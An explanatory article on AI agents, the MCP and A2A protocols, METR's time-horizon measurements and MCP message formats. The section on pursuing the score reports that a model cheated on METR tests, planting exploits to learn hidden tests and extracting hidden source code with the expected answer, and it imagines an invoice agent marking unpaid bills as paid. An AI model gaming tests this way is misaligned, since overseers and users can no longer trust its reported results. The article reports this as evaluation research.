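# Goal-seeking AI agents and the protocols that connect them to tools and to each other

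## What is a goal-seeking agent, and why did agents need common protocols?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action towards a goal, receives the result, and continues until it stops or someone stops it. A language model by itself only produces text. To look up a record or send an email, it needs tools, which are functions it can request, and a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model that runs them. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two open standards now connect agents to the world outside their own software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to data and tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) links one agent to another.

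### One job, step by step

Suppose the accounts manager of a small firm types "Find the invoices that are more than 30 days overdue and write to the customers." The harness puts this into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. On each pass, the model either requests a tool or produces a final message. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it works the same way for invoices.

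| Pass | What the model produces | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to search the accounts for unpaid invoices past the limit | Runs the search and appends the result: three invoices |
| 2 | A request for the three customers' email addresses | Runs the lookup and appends two addresses and one error |
| 3 | A request to search old correspondence with the third customer | Runs the search and appends an address from last spring |
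| 4 | Three requests to send an email, each with its text | Asks the manager for approval if the settings require it, sends the emails, appends the confirmations |
| 5 | A message to the manager: three letters sent, one to an older address | Finds no tool request, shows the message and ends the loop |

The model writes requests, and the harness runs them, blocks them or holds them for approval according to its settings, so the model never accesses the accounts or the mail server directly. According to Bolin, the loop ends when the model stops issuing tool requests and writes a message for the user, which may be an answer or a question. This rule does not check whether the letters went out or reached the right customers. Operators can add stricter limits. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68% restrict them, typically to ten steps or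 fewer before a person intervenes.

Codex resends the whole history with every request, so the prompt grows on each pass. Its size is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that one call can hold, input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. If the accounts manager mentioned early on that one customer disputes its bill and should get no letter, the agent can apply that exception in later steps only if the shorter list preserves it.

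### What "goal-seeking" describes

In the third pass, the agent found that an address was missing and looked for it elsewhere. "Goal-seeking" describes this kind of behaviour, which includes keeping to a job over many steps, putting the parts in a workable order, and finding another way when one fails. People also say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm, which helps them predict what it will do. The behaviour does not show whether the system contains anything that deserves to be called a goal.

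One reason is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A system might send three letters to three customers because it aims to recover the money, to clear the list, or to write a report the manager will accept. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of tennis, where a single victory can satisfy both the goal of winning the match and the goal of winning it by a certain margin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and that a system with other goals could behave well while good behaviour was useful to it.

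Some researchers therefore look inside the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal by its function, as something a system commits to before acting, can reach by different means, and keeps active while it acts. The researchers tested Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model, on 253 programming jobs of two to four sub-tasks each. They found an encoding of the next sub-task in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. They could turn the encoding into a plain description about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line of code, and more than 90% of the time three tokens before the work began. When they moved the encoding into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation with different code in about 87% of trials on average. A second language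 model scored the results and gave credit for partial matches, so these rates are somewhat generous.

This type of model cannot carry an internal state through a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it instead keeps to its goal by repeatedly re-reading the task description, comparing it with the progress visible in the context, and working on what remains. When they changed what the heads read from the task description halfway through a sub-task, the model switched to a different sub-task. If agents in general work this way, the manager's sentence in the prompt keeps the invoice agent on its task, and other text in the prompt could divert it.

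That condition is far from certain, because the experiment covers only short coding jobs and one mid-sized model. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size do not reliably keep to a goal when they meet an obstacle, though such persistence is what makes agents look purposeful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a deeper objection, that probes of internal states cannot measure goal-directedness objectively either, because their results depend on what the researcher takes those states to mean. The evidence suggests that a model can hold something that functions as a short-range plan, but it does not show that the model wants the invoices paid.

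### The integration problem

The invoice agent needs the accounts system, the customer records and the mailbox, and each has its own interface. Without a shared standard, somebody has to write a separate connector to link each AI application to each service. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said it released MCP because every new data source required its own custom implementation.

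Connecting 10 applications to 50 services takes up to 10 × 50 = 500 custom connectors, one for each pair, though few applications need every service. If they all follow one standard, each application and each service implements it once, which makes 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. The standard most clearly reduces the work when something new is added, since an eleventh application would need one implementation instead of up to 50 new connectors. With only two applications and two services, the standard doesn't reduce the work, because four connectors or implementations are needed either way.

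Even with a standard, somebody still has to write the program that exposes the accounts system, choose which functions to offer, and decide who may log in. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project says that implementers spend most of their integration time on this last task, authorisation.

The number of possible connections also multiplies when agents work with one another, as twenty agents form 190 pairs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chains and financial services found that agents built on different frameworks could not hand over work without code written for each pair.

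### Connecting to a tool and connecting to an agent

When the invoice agent searches the accounts, it calls a function with set inputs and gets a result back. If it instead passes an unpaid bill to a collection agency's agent, the second agent receives a task and chooses its own steps. It may ask a question, and it may take days. Under A2A, the second agent does not have to reveal its model, tools, memory or plans to the first, a design rule called opaque execution. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) assigns MCP to an agent's connection to internal tools and data, and A2A to coordination between agents across organisations. In practice the two overlap, because an MCP tool can itself call another agent. Stein counts tools for dealing with third-party agents as one category of MCP tool.

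In either case, a protocol expands what an agent can act on but doesn't make its model more intelligent. Stein separates three properties of an agent that people often conflate. The complexity of the goals it can pursue depends on the model, its context window and its memory. How much it does without asking depends on how somebody configured it. Its action space, meaning what it can act on, depends on its tools. If the invoice agent is connected to the firm's bank, it can move money, but the model is no better at telling a disputed bill from a forgotten one. An error in judgement that used to produce an awkward letter can now produce a wrong payment. Tools can improve the system's results, for example by giving the model current data in place of a guess, but the model itself stays the same.

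An agent's tools can also act outside the limits set by its harness. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails. Anyone who adds a server to Codex therefore relies on whatever protections the server's author built, if any.

### How the two standards developed

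Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025). On 23 June 2025 Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as Google's partners in the new project. IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August.

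Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* describes the foundation as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic co-founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and its backers included Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. MCP's existing maintainers continued to make its technical decisions after the donation.

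A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026. This version added signatures to Agent Cards, the files that describe an agent's identity and skills, so that others can verify who issued a card. On 17 August 2026 A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. A new MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions from the protocol and made every request self-contained.

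### How widely people use them

The most quoted figure for MCP is the number of downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build MCP clients and servers. In December 2025, Anthropic reported more than 97 million downloads a month for the Python and TypeScript SDKs combined. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million a month, and the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion across its main SDKs.

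Downloads are a poor measure of use. Stein, who tracked downloads of finished MCP servers, explains that they count installations rather than tool calls. A coding agent started on a fresh virtual machine can trigger a new download, while a cached copy, a remotely hosted server or a ready-made connector in a chatbot triggers none. Downloads can therefore overstate or understate use, and they overrepresent what developers are trying out. SDK downloads are an even weaker measure, since they may only mean that someone is building something. The growth in downloads does show rising interest among developers, and Stein treats the data as a guide to trends and proportions.

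Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the 177,436 public tools that Stein catalogued up to February 2026, and servers for such work drew 90% of downloads. Over 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, such as editing a file or sending a message, rose from 27% to 65%, while the share going to tools that only read or analyse fell.

Counts of servers vary with the definition. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, unrelated code and projects without clearly described tools. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) list 78,302 candidate server projects but have not yet measured how many are servers. They also searched for projects that connect to servers, and found 16,165 candidate repositories with 9,200 configuration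 entries naming a server. That search covered only a fixed set of file locations in public repositories and missed company systems, so these counts do not establish that supply far exceeds demand. A configuration entry also shows only that someone set up a connection, not that an agent ever used it.

The usual evidence of A2A's adoption is a list of its supporters. The Linux Foundation counted more than 50 organisations at the launch in April 2025 and more than 150 a year later. A week after the second count, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number at over 100 technology companies, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Joining such a list is easy, and a company can support a standard without its agents ever handing a task to another company's agents.

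There is less evidence of actual use, and it comes from interested parties. In the MCP project's July announcement, a director at the software-monitoring firm Honeycomb said that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Anthropic says that millions of people use the roughly 950 servers in Claude's directory every day. The Agentic AI Foundation cites Huawei and Tencent's WeChat as examples for A2A. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, passes long-running tasks to agents inside apps, and WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. The foundation does not give the number of tasks for either.

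## How long a task can an agent finish on its own, and how reliably?

The invoice agent finishes its job in five passes, but many jobs that firms would like to hand over take a person days. An agent's ability to finish these longer jobs depends mostly on its model and harness, and connecting it to more tools does not guarantee success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely cited measure of this ability, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent can complete at a stated success rate.

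### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR describes its current practice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

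METR then runs the agent six times on each task. Software scores the results, and human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating. The last step is a curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic regression that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

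The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent works alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knows the code would often need less time. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one, so chasing a thousand unpaid invoices one after another still counts as a short task.

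### The latest values

When the 2025 paper appeared, the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had reached around 110 minutes. Later models have much longer horizons.

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | Upper end above 20 h |
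| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 h | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | June 2026 | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |

The intervals are so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for the upper limit of its estimate. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With so few, one or two results can move an estimate by many hours.

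METR had already expanded the suite once, in January 2026, when it re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). Most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.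 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why long tasks fail

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often have the skill for each single step but struggle to string many steps together. If a job has n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, the job succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a five-step job about 95% of the time, but a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. Raising its success rate to 99.9% per step raises its chance of completing the 100-step job to about 90%.

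This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents sometimes recover, as the invoice agent did when a lookup failed and it found the missing address in old correspondence. One mistake can also lead to others, because the agent reads its own earlier output on every pass and may build on an error.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a continuous version of the same idea in 2025. In his constant-hazard model, every minute of a task, measured in human time, carries the same risk of a fatal error. Success then halves with each additional stretch of length h:

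P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting this to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon should be roughly a third of its 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit the constant-hazard model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original estimates of the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time as 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. Given the 50% figure, a constant hazard would put the 80% figure at about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. In METR's curve, the two estimates imply that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third, so success falls much more gradually than under a constant hazard.

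The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a constant hazard applied equally to all these tasks, GPT-5 would have succeeded in six out of six runs on fewer than 7% of them. An agent fails some short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon, and reliably solves some long ones, which raises its 50% horizon.

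Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from how METR fits the single curve it uses to estimate both. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was wide. A mistake in regularisation, a setting that constrains the shape of a fitted curve, also affected METR's measurements until METR corrected it in March 2026. The ratio between the two horizons differs between models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

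The difference between the two explanations matters to anyone who wants to rerun an agent after it fails. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of solving each task on every run, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time. If it instead always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest, it still averages 50%, but a second attempt raises the total only to about 58%, and only if someone can tell which attempt worked.

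Many businesses need success rates far above 80%. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies to requests for a 99% horizon that measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that the result would depend heavily on choices of method. Claude Opus 4.5's 99% horizon is about 4 minutes under the constant-hazard model and about 7 seconds on the curve through its two reported points. Neither figure is a measurement, and they are too far apart to be of much use to a buyer who needs 99% reliability. METR does expect the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. If so, the 99% horizon is improving steadily, but its current length is unknown.

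### When an agent pursues the score

All of these estimates assume that a passing score means the agent did the task. That assumption failed in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

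The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard practice, the 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the cheating runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours.

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that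 OpenAI supplied.

METR ran this test under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

An agent that aims for a high score behaves like one that aims to do the task until a shortcut appears. If the accounts manager's firm judged its invoice agent by the number of overdue invoices left on the list, the agent could succeed by marking unpaid invoices as paid. More capable agents may find shortcuts that reviewers miss, and each missed shortcut counts as a success and lengthens the measured horizon. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly depends on how the test is set up.

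### Results outside METR's suite

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences that METR itself lists: software can score every task, no task involves other autonomous agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. He also argues that the people METR timed were too few and unrepresentative. If those people were uniformly slow, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but the doubling time would be unchanged. His objection to the sample therefore weakens the horizon estimates more than the trend. The untidiness of real work is harder to correct for. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

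The suite does not cover computer use, in which an agent operates programs through the screen as a person would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the times come from simulations. The newer model is still well short of a full score on the kind of work the invoice agent would do if a firm's accounts system offered no connection for software.

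A single score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives a stricter figure, again from OpenAI. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, and about 91%, if every question were equally hard. That average is the relevant figure for someone who asks each question once, but the 62.5% is more useful to a firm that needs the same answer every month.

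The most detailed evidence from daily work comes from OpenAI, whose researchers use coding agents to help develop new models. In September 2026 the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports from the same OpenAI account that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful runs on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. All of these runs would count as finished jobs, but an agent working alone might have completed fewer than half of them.

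OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents working unaided succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole improvement.

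These self-reported figures provide a second test of the constant-hazard model, which predicts that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours should therefore fall to about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI reports 35%. This suggests that real research tasks, like METR's, vary in difficulty for reasons other than length.

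OpenAI's researchers also have to check work that looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that such work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Naam, a technology commentator, used the figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time in real laboratory work. His estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart for current models are 33 times longer than his OpenAI estimate and 41 times longer than his Google estimate. He concludes that such charts are badly misleading about real work.

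Part of that difference comes from whose time is measured. METR times newcomers, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster on the same task. If the laboratories' estimates assume a specialist, a factor of ten would reduce the OpenAI gap from 33 to about 3. Untidy tasks and unclear instructions could plausibly explain the rest. His comparison is good evidence that an hour in METR's measurements doesn't equal an hour of an employee's working day, but it is weaker evidence that the measured progress is unreal, since OpenAI's own success rates rose sharply within seven months.

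Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard it sets for employees.

METR has also compared agents with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up an entry that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older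 models turned out to be noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, because it rests on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement.

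## How does the Model Context Protocol connect an agent to data and tools?

MCP sets the format of the messages between an AI application and the programs that give it data and tools. If the firm's accounts system has an MCP server, the harness searches for overdue invoices by sending that server a standard message.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application a person uses, and it contains the harness. A server is a program that offers data or functions. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server. An invoice agent with access to the accounts, the customer records and the mailbox therefore has one host, three clients and three servers.

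A server can offer tools, resources and prompts:

- Tools are functions such as the search for unpaid invoices.
- Resources are pieces of data with their own addresses, such as a file that contains the firm's payment terms.
- Prompts are ready-made templates, such as an outline for a reminder letter.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls what each server receives. Information still moves between servers in ordinary use. For example, the customers' email addresses enter the model's context from the records server, and the model then includes them in a call to the mail server.

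Clients and servers exchange messages in the JSON-RPC format. Each request is structured text with a method name, parameters and an ID, and the reply repeats the ID so the sender can match it to the request.

A local server runs on the same machine as the host. The client launches it and exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client sends each message to a single web address over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the messages the same meaning in both cases. The main practical difference is how the server checks who is calling. A local server takes its credentials from its environment, while a remote one should follow MCP's authorisation rules.

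### One request from start to finish

The client may begin by calling `server/discover` to get the protocol versions and features that the server supports. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) gives a sample reply that lists one version, two features (tools and resources), the server's name and a line of instructions for the client. Every server must support this method, but a client can skip it and send an ordinary request. If the server doesn't support the protocol version used in that request, the error message lists the versions it does support.

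Next, the client sends `tools/list`. For each tool, the reply gives a name, usually a plain-language description, and an `inputSchema`, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. It may also include annotations about the tool's behaviour, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The host puts the definitions into the model's prompt, so the model's choice of tool depends heavily on what the server's author wrote.

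The client does not have to fetch this list before every job. The reply contains `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh (300,000 for five minutes), and `cacheScope`, which is `public` if different users may share a stored copy and `private` if they may not. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, clients may ignore both fields, and the Python SDK sets the time to zero by default, so a server's author has to set a longer time for clients to benefit from caching. Servers should also keep the tools in a fixed order, so that the opening of the prompt stays the same and model providers can reuse their earlier processing of it.

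The model then reads the manager's instruction alongside the tool definitions and requests `search_invoices`. This step happens between the host and its model, and MCP doesn't specify how the model chooses. The host has to work out which server the tool belongs to. Tool names are unique only within a server, so if the accounts and mail servers both offer a tool named `search`, the host needs to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix.

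The client now sends the call. This message follows the pattern in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), with the invoice search in place of its weather example:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_invoices

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
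  "params": {
    "name": "search_invoices",
    "arguments": { "overdue_more_than_days": 30 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "InvoiceAssistant",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the gap are HTTP headers, and the part in braces is the body.

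| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST /mcp` | The server's single address for all MCP messages |
| `Content-Type` | The format of the body |
| `Accept` | The reply formats the client can read: one JSON object, or a stream that can report progress before the result |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | A copy of the version given in `_meta` |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | Copies of the method and the tool's name |
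| `jsonrpc` | The version of JSON-RPC |
| `id` | The number that the reply will repeat |
| `method` | The operation, here a tool call |
| `name`, `arguments` | The tool, and the inputs the model chose for it |
| `protocolVersion` | The MCP version that applies to this request (required) |
| `clientInfo` | The application's name and version (recommended) |
| `clientCapabilities` | The optional features the client supports (required, but it can be empty); `elicitation` means it can put a question to the user |

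The headers repeat parts of the body so that machines between the client and the server, such as a gateway that limits traffic, can route or block a call without reading the body. If the two differed, a gateway might approve a call with `search_invoices` in its header while the server ran `delete_invoice` from the body. Servers that read the body must therefore reject any request whose headers don't match it.

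Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that nobody verifies `clientInfo`, so servers should not use it for security decisions. It also requires servers to reject any request that lacks either required `_meta` field. The sample message in the project's release announcement lacks both, so developers who copy it will get an error from any server that follows the specification.

The accounts server runs the search and replies:

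```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Overdue: 1041, 1057, 1063" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "invoices": [1041, 1057, 1063] },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

A `resultType` of `complete` means the server has finished with the request. The `content` field contains text, images or audio, and the optional `structuredContent` holds the same data in a form that software can check and process. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the loop continues.

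Both fields can hold the same output, and the server's author cannot tell which one a given client will show to the model. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges this problem in its roadmap and promises a single rule.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the client names a tool that doesn't exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which the model can rarely fix. If the tool itself fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to `true` and an explanation. Clients should pass that explanation to the model so that it can correct its request. The server could report the failed address lookup in the invoice job this way, and the model could then look for the address elsewhere.

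### Why the new version has no sessions

Under the previous version, 2025-11-25, a client had to send an `initialize` request, wait for the reply and confirm that it was ready before it could do anything else. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to attach to every later request.

Sessions caused trouble for large services, which run many copies, or instances, of a server behind a load balancer that spreads requests among them. A client with a session had to return to the instance that opened it, unless the operator gave all the instances a shared store of session data. Version 2026-07-28 removes both the handshake and the session. Each request carries its own protocol version and capabilities, so one instance can answer `tools/list` and another can answer the `tools/call` that follows.

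The new design makes some failures harder to recover from. Under the changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026), a client can no longer resume a broken reply stream and has to send the request again under a new ID. The server must treat the break as a cancellation and should stop work, but it may already have acted. Repeating a search does no harm, but the server could send a letter twice unless its author has guarded against duplicates.

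The change also breaks compatibility with older software, so some servers support both designs during the transition. pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* describes a server that handles both the original 2024 version and the new one. The server treats a request as new-style if its `_meta` field contains a protocol version. A client can try a new-style request first and fall back to `initialize` if the reply shows that the server is older.

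### How state survives between calls

Many jobs still need a server to remember something from one call to the next. The specification's example is a shopping basket. The model calls a tool named `create_basket`, and the server stores an empty basket and returns an identifier:

```json
{ "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3" }
```

To add something, the model calls `add_item` and includes the same identifier among the arguments:

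```json
{ "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "PAPER-A4" }
```

The server looks up the basket under that key. The identifier is an explicit handle, which MCP treats as ordinary text. Any instance can serve the second call, as long as all instances can reach the stored baskets. An application that keeps its own data therefore still needs shared storage after the protocol's sessions are removed.

The Model Context Protocol project argues that handles often work better than hidden session data, because the model can see them, combine them across tools and pass them from one step to the next. It cites its own experience but no measurements. The model also has to keep track of the handle. If the harness compacts a long conversation and drops `bsk_a1b2c3`, the basket still exists but the model can no longer refer to it.

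Servers should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. If a server does not identify its callers, anyone who has the handle can use the basket, so the handle should be hard to guess and should expire. The server's author should state the expiry rule in the description of the tool that creates the handle. If the model uses an expired handle, the server should return a tool error that explains the problem, so the model can create a new basket.

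### A call that needs a person's answer

Suppose the model calls `send_email` for the third customer, and the mail server finds that the firm has not written to that address since last spring. The server can ask for confirmation before it sends anything. It answers the call with this result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
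      "confirm_address": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "No letters to this address since spring. Send?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirmed"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k7Qm2x"
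  }
}
```

This reply ends the first request, and the server does not have to keep anything in memory while it waits. The host shows the manager the question. When she agrees, the client repeats the original call with a new ID and adds two fields to its `params`:

```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_address": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "confirmed": true }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "k7Qm2x"
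}
```

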